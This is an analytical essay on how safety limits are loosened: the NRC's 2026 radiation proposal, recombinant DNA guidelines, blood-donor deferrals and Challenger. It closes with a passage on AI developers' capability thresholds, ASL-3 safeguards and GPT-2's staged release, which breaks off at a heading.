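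The Commission drafted its own proposal largely out of public view. State radiation officials wrote to it about LNT and ALARA in January 2026. Its chairman replied in a letter, Nieh (2026), that under another presidential order the agency's rulemakings were "currently nonpublic" and that the officials could comment once the draft appeared. But the agency briefed state regulators that February. That month, Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, argued in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* (2026) that any change should rest on the best available science and on a process that maintains public trust.

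The agency released the proposal on 1 July 2026 and formally published it on 15 July. It rejected determinate limits for cancer because there is no scientific consensus on a threshold dose. A regulator who wanted to set the cancer limit below a threshold, as is done for skin burns, would probably have to tighten the rule for workers, because even the highest threshold that Gilbert and colleagues thought possible, 10 mSv, is only a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

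### What would replace ALARA

The proposal would delete ALARA and require a "graded approach to dose management", in which employers must take specified steps once expected doses pass set levels. The Commission gives three examples for workers. Above 1 mSv a year, employers must provide radiation training. Above 5 mSv, they must monitor each worker's dose. Above 50 mSv, they must follow a special procedure for exceeding the limit. The training and monitoring rules already exist, and neither requires anyone to reduce doses.

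The proposed wording would also change the purpose of the duty, requiring a company to use its procedures and equipment to keep doses "within the limits". The operator in the valve example would comply at 8 mSv per worker without considering shielding, provided that each worker's total for the year stayed below 50 mSv.

The Commission plans to issue guidance on when further protection is worthwhile. An acceptable test would be to spend up to $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is 1 rem (10 mSv) of dose, summed over everyone exposed. The Commission gets this figure by multiplying the value society places on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. With the ICRP's slope, the figure implies about $10 million per death prevented. Shielding that spared the four valve workers 16 mSv in total would be worth $8,320, so the operator could turn it down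 at $10,000 and should buy it at $5,000.

This test is clearer than "reasonable", but it still depends on the linear model because the calculation multiplies by a risk per rem. However, the test would appear in guidance that describes one acceptable method, which the Commission intends to issue after the rule. The regulation would not contain the dollar figure.

For the public, the guidance would let companies ignore projected doses below 0.25 mSv a year and use the cost test for doses between that level and the limit. The proposal would also raise the ceiling on doses from routine air emissions, now 0.1 mSv a year, to 0.25. The Commission calculates that someone exposed at the proposed ceiling for 70 years would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a fatal cancer from the emissions, compared with 1 in 2,900 at the present ceiling. The EPA studied 412 facilities before the present ceiling took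 effect and found that most caused doses of 0.01 mSv a year or less. None exceeded 0.1, so existing sites of that kind would have had little need for a higher ceiling.

### Whether the dose limits really stay the same

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed changes would keep the main annual dose limits for workers and the public. The chairman said in the agency's press release, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged," but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists "higher public dose and effluent thresholds" among the changes. Several other provisions would allow people to receive more than the main limits or make the agency less likely to learn about it.

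| Provision (doses in mSv) | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for workers | 50 | 50 |
| Planned doses above that limit | Up to 100 in a year; at most 250 of such doses in a lifetime | Up to 100 in a year; at most 250 from all work over five years |
| Unplanned worker dose that a company must report | Above 50 in a year | Above 250 over five years |
| Annual limit for the public | 1 | 1 |
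| Higher public limit that a company may request | Up to 5 | No stated maximum |
| Public dose that a company must report | Above 1 in a year | Above 5 over five years |
| Calculated dose outside a reactor site in the likelier design accidents | 25 or 63 | 100 |

The current procedure for planned doses above the limit (second row) has existed since 1991, but no company has reported using it. The Commission blames the paperwork, which includes checking a worker's lifetime record. The proposed "planned occupational dose limit extension" would require records for only the current year and the previous four. A company could authorise the extra dose itself after telling the worker about the risks, but not for minors or women who have declared a pregnancy.

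The Commission argues that the annual limit is a tool for controlling long-term risk, so workers can safely exceed it in one year if they received less in others. This is correct on the linear model, because 100 mSv in one year and none in the next carry the same risk as 50 in each. But most workers receive only a small fraction of the limit. Someone who had received 5 mSv in each of the last four years could now receive 100, and most of that would be extra lifetime dose, because under current practice they would never have used the rest of the allowance.

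Under the draft, a dose received under an extension also would not count towards the ordinary limit in later years. Read literally, that would let a worker who had received almost no dose for four years receive 100 mSv in each of the next two years and 50 mSv in each of the three after that, a total of 350 mSv in five years. The Commission says in its explanation that multi-year averages would control such doses, so this may be a drafting error.

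Under the reporting change, exceeding a limit by accident would still be illegal, but companies could leave more breaches unreported. Suppose a worker received 10 mSv a year for four years, then accidentally accumulated 150 mSv over several months. The five-year total would be 190 mSv, and the company would not have to report the breach under this rule, although 150 mSv is three times the annual limit. Separate requirements to notify the agency of incidents would remain.

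Any company could also apply for a public limit above 1 mSv. The existing option, which stops at 5 mSv, was meant for sites that could not meet the limit when it took effect in the 1990s. Applicants would have to explain why they need the higher limit, for how long, and why it would still protect the public. There is a good argument for some of these exceptions, because the general limit is based on lifetime exposure, whereas a delivery driver may spend a few hours a year on the site. For people living outside the site, the Commission expects to approve mainly exceptions that are temporary or affect few people, but the regulation itself would not contain that restriction.

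People who care for patients treated with radioactive drugs could receive up to 20 mSv while the patient is in hospital and 50 mSv after discharge, for each course of treatment. These caregivers accept the risk and also want the benefit, and the Commission has already allowed 20 mSv in hospitals through individual exemptions.

### Savings, and a cost that is missing

The estimated savings come to about $10.5 million a year, of which industry would get $9.53 million. This is a modest sum for a change that the Commission links to quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity. The Commission expects to eliminate roughly 37,000 hours of paperwork each year, but about 33,000 of those hours are unrelated to reactors. They are in industrial radiography, where technicians use radioactive sources to inspect welds and other metal parts.

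The Commission says its analysis also discusses factors it could not quantify. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) criticises that analysis for counting higher exposure of workers and the public as a benefit and never calculating it. The group, whose members include many former EPA staff, says more exposure is a cost.

At the Commission's own figure of $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 person-rem of extra radiation a year would cancel out the $10.5 million in annual savings, ignoring inflation since 2014. That is an extra 1 mSv a year for each of 20,000 workers, and on the linear model it would cause about one additional cancer death for each year of exposure. The change would pass the Commission's cost test only if doses rose by less than this.

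A larger benefit may come from reactors that companies would build only under the new rules. If these reactors made electricity cheaper or reduced air pollution, that could be worth far more than $10.5 million a year. But the Commission does not yet seem to know which designs would benefit. It asks commenters to describe the projects that would use the higher public limits and, if possible, to quantify the benefits.

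### The case for dropping ALARA

Supporters of the change say ALARA has no stopping point. Because under the linear model no dose is harmless, an inspector can always suggest another reduction, and a company that fears enforcement may agree without asking whether the benefit justifies the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as a drift from requiring reasonable reductions to expecting every available one. The problem is plausible, and a dollar limit would address it. But the agency could add that limit to ALARA and still require reductions that cost less than the limit. It rejects only clarifying ALARA as unlikely to last, but cites no attempt to do so.

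The second complaint is uneven treatment. Companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend well above the Commission's figure. The Commission also says that a vague standard invites selective enforcement, though it cites no case. Differences in spending do not by themselves show unfair enforcement. Some companies may spend more because a worker who reaches an internal dose limit has to stop work, or because they value safety more than the Commission does.

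The most important argument for the change, and the hardest to judge, is that ALARA may add to the cost of new reactor designs. The Commission suggests that excessive use of ALARA may discourage nuclear power and so do society more harm than the radiation itself. The law firm Pillsbury, in *NRC Radiation Framework Revisions* (2026), expects that the revisions could bring "meaningful cost and burden reductions". Designers may well save on shielding, land around a reactor or equipment for accidents. But to show that ALARA prevents useful reactors from being built, supporters would need to identify designs that are economically viable only without it, and the Commission's estimate of savings does not identify any.

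### The case for keeping it

Critics expect doses to rise towards the limits. The Commission itself says that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits because companies work to manage doses, generally based on ALARA. On the linear model, a worker who receives 1 mSv a year for 30 years has about a 1 in 670 chance of dying from a cancer caused by the exposure. At the limit of 50 mSv a year, the chance is 1 in 13. Nobody expects typical doses to rise that far, but the limit alone gives much weaker protection than workers have been getting.

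The Commission replies that existing radiation programmes would comply with the new rules, so companies could keep them. Critics, however, are concerned that companies would choose to change them. Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies, suggests that they consider whether removing ALARA from their programmes would bring operational or economic benefits. Some will probably find that it would. Companies would still have reasons to protect their workers, including lawsuits, recruitment and the cost of replacing anyone who reaches the dose limit, but they would lose the legal incentive to make cheap reductions in doses already far below it.

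Low doses under ALARA are also poor evidence that ALARA is unnecessary, because ALARA may be what keeps them low. Only a comparison with similar workplaces without ALARA could settle this. The many states that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the Commission might have provided one, but the proposal would require all of them to remove ALARA too and to adopt essentially the same wording on managing doses.

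The critics' third objection is that the science has not changed. The Commission largely agrees, since it is keeping the linear model. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports this part of the proposal but has concerns about other parts, according to a summary by McGuire. The Commission answers that it does not need new science to correct a rule that people have applied badly. That is fair if the rule's costs exceed its benefits, but showing that they do again requires an estimate of the extra dose.

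The Commission treats uncertainty about the cancer risk from low doses as a reason to loosen a limit, but it treats uncertainty about cataracts as a reason to wait before tightening one. Growing evidence suggests that radiation can cause cataracts at lower doses than scientists once thought, and in 2016 a US advisory council recommended cutting the annual limit for the lens of the eye from 150 to 50 mSv. The Commission calls these findings preliminary and keeps the limit at 150, although it excludes the lens from the new extensions. It notes that 150 is less than half of the ICRP's revised threshold of about 500. But if the damage accumulates, a worker at the annual limit would pass 500 in the fourth year.

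### The grounds for the proposal

Most of the proposal would loosen limits because they cost too much and are unclear, with political urgency as a further reason. None of these arguments depends on low doses being less dangerous than scientists thought.

In two places, though, the Commission argues that the hazard may be smaller. To justify higher air emissions, it says that earlier regulators gave too little weight to uncertainty in the risk estimates and to evidence that cells adapt to low doses. To justify the 100 mSv figure for reactor accidents, it says there is a reasonable likelihood that scientists have overestimated the cancer risk below that dose. This is hard to reconcile with its refusal to replace the linear model. Scientists may also have underestimated the risk, and the INWORKS estimates for doses below 100 mGy are higher than the estimate for all doses. The Commission also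 argues that reactor accidents are very unlikely and that the present criteria take a great deal of staff time, an argument that does not depend on the size of the hazard.

The proposal does not name any observation that would trigger a return to the old rule. A separate presidential order requires expiry dates for many energy regulations, but the Commission concluded that the order does not cover these changes and set no date for them. The proposal would also leave less information that could reveal a problem. Companies would report fewer overexposures, and they could replace a monitored worker's exact dose with a note that it was too small to record, generally below 0.5 mSv in a year. Over 30 years, a worker's record could omit up to 15 mSv this way. The average career dose in INWORKS was about 18 mGy, so future researchers could lose much of the detail they need to estimate the risk from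 low doses.

The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026. If the Commission adopts the rule, it could take effect in early 2027, according to ASNT, a professional society for people who inspect industrial materials. Opponents would generally have to wait for the final version to challenge it in court, because federal courts review only the agency's final decisions.

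## Loosening in stages: recombinant DNA, blood donation and the Challenger warning

The radiation proposal of 2026 would relax many rules at once, and it does not specify any finding that would lead regulators to restore any of them. Regulators who are unsure how large a hazard is can be more careful by loosening a limit in stages. They relax it by one step, measure what happens, and then either relax it further or restore it.

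Suppose a limit prevents 100 injuries a year if the hazard is real, and investigators would need a year to notice that injuries had risen. Abolishing the limit would cause 100 injuries before anyone reacted, whereas a step that exposed people to a tenth of the hazard would cause 10. But smaller steps make harm harder to detect. As with low radiation doses, detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many people, so a regulator who takes very small steps may detect no harm at each one and abolish the limit without having learned anything. Loosening in stages also fails if harm begins abruptly at a threshold dose, because harmless steps below the threshold do not show that the next step is harmless.

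Loosening a limit in stages works best when the result that would restore the limit is named in advance. For example, a hospital that starts sending patients home a day earlier after an operation might commit to returning to the old rule if more than 3 per cent of them come back with complications within a week. If the hospital chooses the figure after seeing the results, the managers who wanted the beds can usually find a reason to accept 4 per cent.

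### Recombinant DNA and the 1976 guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people, and he postponed that part of the work. In July 1974 a committee he led asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

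About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes their fears that an inserted gene might cause a bacterium to make a poison, help it to cause disease or live in new places, or get into animal or plant cells and change them. Nobody had seen any of this happen. Two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, rarely passed genes to other gut bacteria. James Watson, who had helped to call for the moratorium, now wanted it lifted without the detailed restrictions being proposed. A group called Science for the People wanted it extended until the public had a say. The participants agreed that work should go on with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement.

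The scientists had no good way to check their fears, because the experiments that could have measured the danger were the ones they thought too dangerous to do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, therefore based its 1976 guidelines largely on conjecture. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice, P2 added restricted access, P3 required air to flow into the room and not out of it, and P4 required a sealed laboratory with airlocks and showers.

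The guidelines also used biological containment, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted at Asilomar and which meant working with bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, was the standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a crippled version whose inserted DNA had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a version that had also passed tests in animals or people. Putting random pieces of monkey or human DNA into *E. coli* required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. NIH banned some experiments, including work with genes for the most potent toxins and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

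### Testing a worst case

In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess K-12. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA could not turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. After half a century in laboratories, it did not settle in the human gut, and researchers had failed to make it fully pathogenic even by adding known virulence genes. Fredrickson points out that a working group had made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb them.

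Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. This reduced concern about random fragments, but not about genes that scientists had rebuilt without the interruptions so that bacteria could use them.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH then designed an experiment to test whether the feared accident could happen. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses and causes tumours in newborn rodents. Working in a P4 laboratory, their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12 and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. If the virus had escaped from the bacteria, the mice would have made antibodies against it. Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. When the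 researchers cut the viral DNA free of the bacterial DNA, it became infectious again, which showed that it still worked.

In a less reassuring result, some mice became infected when the team injected them with a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Infection took far more of this material than of polyoma itself.

### What NIH relaxed and what it kept

NIH relaxed the rules in four main steps.

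| In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Several classes of experiment became exempt, and most others needed less containment |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 needed only P1 and registration with a local committee |
| July 1981 | Most work with K-12 and baker's yeast became exempt |
| April 1982 | The outright bans ended, and national review replaced them for the experiments of most concern |

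After 1982 scientists still needed national approval to clone genes for the most lethal toxins, to spread drug resistance that could hamper treatment, or to release recombinant organisms. NIH's advisers also rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. In 1990 the advisory committee was still meeting and still used the definition of recombinant DNA it had used since 1976.

Critics mainly objected that the K-12 exemption went further than the evidence supported. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the polyoma results did not demonstrate safety, since one form of recombinant DNA had infected mice by a route that polyoma does not use in nature. Stuart Levy had found that disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than expected. Roy Curtiss, who had developed the strains, raised this with NIH even though, according to the National Library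 of Medicine, he had come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and had called for easier containment. The historian Susan Wright later argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the Falmouth conclusion about epidemics had drawn attention away from smaller accidents, such as gut bacteria that made a hormone inside a single laboratory worker.

NIH's defenders could reply that the risk should be compared with that of the natural virus. Microbiologists already handled animal viruses on open benches, and putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it far less infectious. This is a strong answer for viral DNA, because the experiment used an entire working virus and most laboratories would handle only fragments. It doesn't address Wright's hormone example, which the polyoma experiment could not test. The steps of 1980 and 1981 therefore relied on Falmouth and general biology for some hazards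 that nobody had tried to reproduce.

Later experience supports NIH's decision to loosen its limits. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless recombinant DNA experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. American scientists had completed more than 250 investigations by 1978, but under containment that might have hidden a hazard. The record since the early 1980s is better evidence because most work with *E. coli* K-12 has needed very little containment.

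### Blood donation

In September 1985 the FDA recommended that blood centres permanently turn away any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977. AIDS was concentrated among gay and bisexual men, and thousands of people had already caught HIV from transfusions or clotting products. Before testing began that year, the risk of HIV was about 1 in 2,500 units of blood. By 2022 the estimated risk had fallen to 1 in 1.47 million transfusions, according to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023).

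The argument for loosening the limits on blood donation was that testing had improved, although HIV in donated blood was as dangerous as it had been in 1985. Since 1999 blood centres have used nucleic acid tests, which can usually detect the virus's genetic material within two weeks of infection. The remaining danger comes mainly from people who donate during the "window period", after they catch HIV but before a test can detect it. A man who last had sex ten years ago cannot be in that window, so turning him away did not reduce this danger.

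The United States loosened the rule in three steps, each some years after England. The English dates come from *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England*.

| Rule for men who have sex with men | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 12 months after sex with a man | 2011 | 2015 |
| Wait 3 months | 2017 | 2020 |
| Same individual questions for every donor | 2021 | 2023 |

Before the 2015 change, a US government working group organised studies of donors' behaviour, their understanding of the questionnaire and errors in releasing quarantined blood. The FDA also had data showing no safety problem in Australia and other countries with shorter deferrals. It set up the Transfusion Transmissible Infections Monitoring System (TTIMS) to track infections in donors before and after each change. Two years of TTIMS data showed no increase in risk under the 12-month rule. In April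 2020 the FDA cut the deferral to three months, citing these data, experience in Britain and Canada, and the fact that tests could detect infections within three months. It acted at once because the pandemic had caused a blood shortage.

Since 2023, blood centres have asked every donor about new or multiple sexual partners in the past three months. Anyone who reports either must wait three months if they have also had anal sex, which carries a much higher risk of HIV than other kinds of sex. This loosens the rule for a gay man with one long-term partner but tightens it for a woman who has had anal sex with a new boyfriend.

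Other restrictions stayed. People who have injected non-prescription drugs or exchanged sex for money still wait three months to donate, and those on treatment for HIV can never donate. The FDA also recommended that people who take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that prevent HIV infection, wait three months after a pill and two years after an injection. If someone catches HIV despite PrEP, the drugs can delay its detection. A transfusion may infect the recipient even when a test finds no virus, because it delivers so much blood directly into a vein.

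### What the models and the ADVANCE study could predict

Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, reviewed 14 modelling studies of looser donor rules. Shortening the deferral from 12 months to three or four added at most 0.003 HIV-positive units per million donations. In the highest estimate, ending the three-month deferral quadrupled the risk, but this added only 0.04 infected units per million donations, or one per 25 million. A blood bank could object to the fourfold increase while a health economist called the same result negligible.

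These models deserve only moderate trust. Researchers had validated just two of the 14. Six models published between 2003 and 2013 all predicted more HIV-positive male donors than Australia, Canada and Britain later found, perhaps because their assumptions about future conditions were wrong. These overestimates are reassuring about HIV, but none of the models covered syphilis or hepatitis C. One American model estimated 49 extra HIV-positive units a year if blood centres dropped all their risk-based deferrals, including those for drug injection and sex work. This estimate rests on very weak evidence, but it supports keeping the other deferrals.

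The FDA helped pay for the ADVANCE study, which tested whether individual questions could identify gay and bisexual men at low risk. Researchers in eight American metropolitan areas recruited sexually active men who wanted to give blood. Of the 1,566 who completed a questionnaire and a blood test, four had HIV, and none had caught it recently. Among the 789 HIV-negative men who had not used PrEP in the past three months, 66.2 per cent would have passed the question about multiple partners because they had had only one partner or no anal sex.

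ADVANCE therefore showed that many men excluded by the old rule could pass the new questions, but its investigators acknowledge that it was too small to show that the new questions were as safe. By the rule of three, finding no recent infections among 1,566 men is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 520. The participants were also volunteers, and the study excluded men who knew they had HIV. ADVANCE alone could not have justified the FDA's decision. The FDA also relied heavily on the tests and on the experience of Britain and Canada, which had reported no safety problems since introducing similar questions.

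### Infections among donors since the changes

*Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarises TTIMS data from about 60 per cent of the US blood supply between 2017 and 2023. New HIV infections fell from 2.22 per 100,000 person-years under the 12-month rule to 1.03 under the three-month rule. The estimated risk of an infected donation going undetected in the window period fell from about one in 2.2 million donations to one in 4.3 million.

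The shorter wait probably did not cause this fall. HIV prevention improved over the same years, and infections among donors might have fallen further under the old rule. But the level of risk matters more to patients who need blood than its cause does, and the risk was very low after the loosening. Emilya Huseynova of the American Red Cross, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2025) that the work showed how policy could maintain safety and "promote fairness in donor eligibility". Fairness was a large part of the case for change, since the models predicted that donors or donations would increase by only 0.04 to 2.1 per cent.

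The evidence on individual donor assessment (IDA) is newer and comes mostly from conference presentations. *No Increase in Transfusion-Transmitted HIV or Hepatitis B Following Implementation of IDA* (2024), from AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists, covers one large blood collector for a year before and a year after the change. AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025) covers four collectors and 18.15 million donations, split almost equally between the 15 months before and the 15 months after. HIV and hepatitis B were stable overall, but HIV rose slightly in some subgroups, including donors aged 25 to 54 and Hispanic donors. Huseynova, who presented the data, called for further monitoring.

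Nobody could detect a change in transmissions from data of this size. At a risk of 0.23 per million, about 9 million donations would include only two infected units that passed the tests, and a doubling to four could easily be chance. Investigators therefore count infections that the tests catch, which are much more common. If more HIV-positive people start donating, that count should rise before many patients are harmed.

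The count could still miss a dangerous change in who donates. Someone worried about a recent encounter might give blood to get a free HIV test and, if infected, would be more likely than other infected donors to be in the window period. If this became more common, the infections that blood centres catch should be more recent on average. AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) instead reports that first-time donors with HIV had been infected for longer on average after the rules were loosened.

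Results from abroad are similar. AABB's *Brazilian Data Confirm IDA Not Associated With Increased HIV Risk* (2025) reports no increase in HIV incidence among donors at five Brazilian centres after the country adopted individual assessment in 2020. In England, monitoring found no immediate effect on blood safety, but it also found donors with syphilis who had not disclosed that they were taking PrEP. This is worrying because PrEP can hide an HIV infection from the tests.

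The least reassuring result in the large American comparison was the rise in syphilis, from 35.43 to 45.20 per 100,000 donations. Huseynova attributed this to the national increase in syphilis, which may be right, but Mosselmans and colleagues cite data from countries with individual assessment showing higher syphilis rates among donors who are men who have sex with men. Blood centres test for syphilis, so the rise matters mainly as a sign that more donors may have been exposed to sexually transmitted infections.

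### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, each about 7 millimetres thick. The design required that hot gas never damage either ring. NASA loosened this standard one flight at a time, without ever deciding to abandon it.

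| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 1.3 mm | It seemed to be an isolated problem |
| February 1984 | More erosion | Engineers calculated a maximum of 2.3 mm, and a ring with 2.4 mm missing had held in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary ring in two joints | The backup ring should hold |
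| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary ring had failed and the backup was eroded | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

Each flight that returned safely seemed to show that the seals could withstand more damage than engineers had assumed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to its 1986 report. NASA officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman wrote that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". A bridge designed to carry a load without cracking does not have a safety factor of three if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

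The record of safe flights was also short. By the rule of three, 24 launches without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 8. Feynman found that some NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

Earlier flights did provide useful evidence about cold weather, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol analysed it properly. On the eve of the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The damage on that flight had been among the worst, but rings had also been damaged on a flight at 24°C, so the cold did not seem decisive. The commission, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, also counted the flights without damage. The rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only 3 of 20 at 19°C or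 above. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. In Thiokol's 1985 laboratory tests, a compressed ring at 10°C had failed to spring back into contact within ten minutes, and the joint that failed on Challenger was colder still, at about −2°C.

### Where the Rogers Commission and Diane Vaughan differ

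The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed. NASA managers challenged the engineers' recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own staff. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. The senior officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. The commission also criticised the managers of the booster programme for failing to pass on the history of the seals and for waiving the launch constraint flight after flight.

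The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on years of work with documents and interviews. In her account, the managers followed NASA's rules. A waiver was a normal, documented procedure, and the engineers who objected in January 1986 belonged to the same group that had repeatedly accepted the erosion. Each time the group saw damage, it investigated, found a technical reason to accept it, and used the new level of damage as the baseline for the next flight. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". On the night before the launch, the engineers lacked the kind of quantitative argument required in NASA's culture, so their warning looked weak even to people who wanted to be careful.

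The two explanations call for different remedies. If the Rogers Commission is right, better communication and protection for dissenting engineers might have prevented the accident. If Vaughan is right, managers could have passed on every document and still launched, because the people who knew the most about the seals had come to regard the damage as normal. The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports her view. NASA redesigned the joint and changed its management after Challenger, but then grew used to insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia. Vaughan's account is less convincing about the night before the Challenger launch. The managers were no longer judging familiar damage, since nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold, and several engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe. In a staged loosening, the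 people who want the next step should have to show that it is safe.

### How the three cases compare

| | Recombinant DNA | Blood donation | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the evidence | NIH, which also funded the research and wrote the rules | The FDA, blood centres and foreign blood services | NASA and the company that built the boosters |
| Did they test the worst case? | Yes for viral DNA, but not for every feared product | No, they relied on models and other countries' experience | No, the launch was about 14°C colder than any before |
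| Could monitoring detect harm in time? | Doubtful for an organism that had begun to spread | Yes for infections with a good test | Yes, damaged rings came back from earlier flights |
| Could they undo a step? | The rule, but not the spread of an organism | The rule, but not a patient's infection | Yes, until the boosters ignited |

All three bodies had an interest in the result, so self-interest does not explain why only NASA's loosening ended in disaster. Openness may partly explain the difference. NIH published its polyoma experiments, and critics could attack them in a leading journal before NIH relaxed its rules again. Foreign blood services could contradict the FDA if infections rose in their own countries. Few people outside NASA and its contractors knew enough about the O-rings to object.

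Good monitoring and a worst-case test can each partly make up for the lack of the other. NIH had no reliable way to spot an escaped gene early, so it needed an experiment that tried to cause the accident. The FDA could manage without such a test because infections in donors would give an early warning. That warning would not help with a new virus for which no test exists. Mosselmans and colleagues point out that choosing donors carefully is then the main protection, and they give mpox, which spread through sexual contact in 2022, as an example of an emerging disease.

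NASA had the clearest warning of the three and the simplest remedy, which was to stop flying until Thiokol had fixed the joint. It could have used the original design standard as the condition for tightening the limit again, so that any erosion grounded the fleet. Instead, engineers decided how much erosion was acceptable after they had seen it.

NIH and the FDA also took their main steps without setting a numerical condition for tightening the rules again. The FDA promised to keep monitoring the blood supply, but it did not say what infection rate would bring the three-month wait back. That rate would need to be chosen carefully. If the FDA had promised to restore the wait whenever any sexually transmitted infection rose by a quarter among donors, the 28 per cent rise in syphilis would have triggered it, even if donors were only following the national trend. A better condition would compare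 donors with the general population and give most weight to recent HIV infections, because tests can miss them.

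## How AI safety limits have been loosened so far, and on what grounds

AI developers write most of their own safety limits and largely judge for themselves whether they have kept to them, whereas government agencies wrote most of the limits described so far and decided when to loosen them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy setting such limits for AI in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies in their laws.

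### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, or the testers cannot rule that out, the developer is supposed to have the safeguards ready before going further.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic maintains safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some are classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because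 anyone who stole them could run a copy without the classifiers.

In toxicology terms, a model's ability is the hazard, and safeguards reduce the exposure. A developer can loosen a safety limit by raising the ability threshold that triggers safeguards or by weakening the safeguards themselves. It can also weaken its promise about what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time, though this has no effect until a model reaches the threshold.

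### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a version about a twelfth the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November.

Between these steps OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions it had already released, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its other findings were mixed. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, only slightly above the 6.72 for the August version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought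 that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. Meanwhile, two computer scientists had built and published their own copy of the full model.

The search found no evidence of misuse, but it is unclear how likely it was to detect any, since people who post machine-written spam have no reason to announce it. The survey was more useful because it suggested that the last step would add little to what people could already do with the August version, so experience with that version was a fair guide. OpenAI therefore had some evidence that the hazard was small, and a rival copy made the limit hard to keep. But OpenAI could not have restored the limit if it had been wrong, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

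### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

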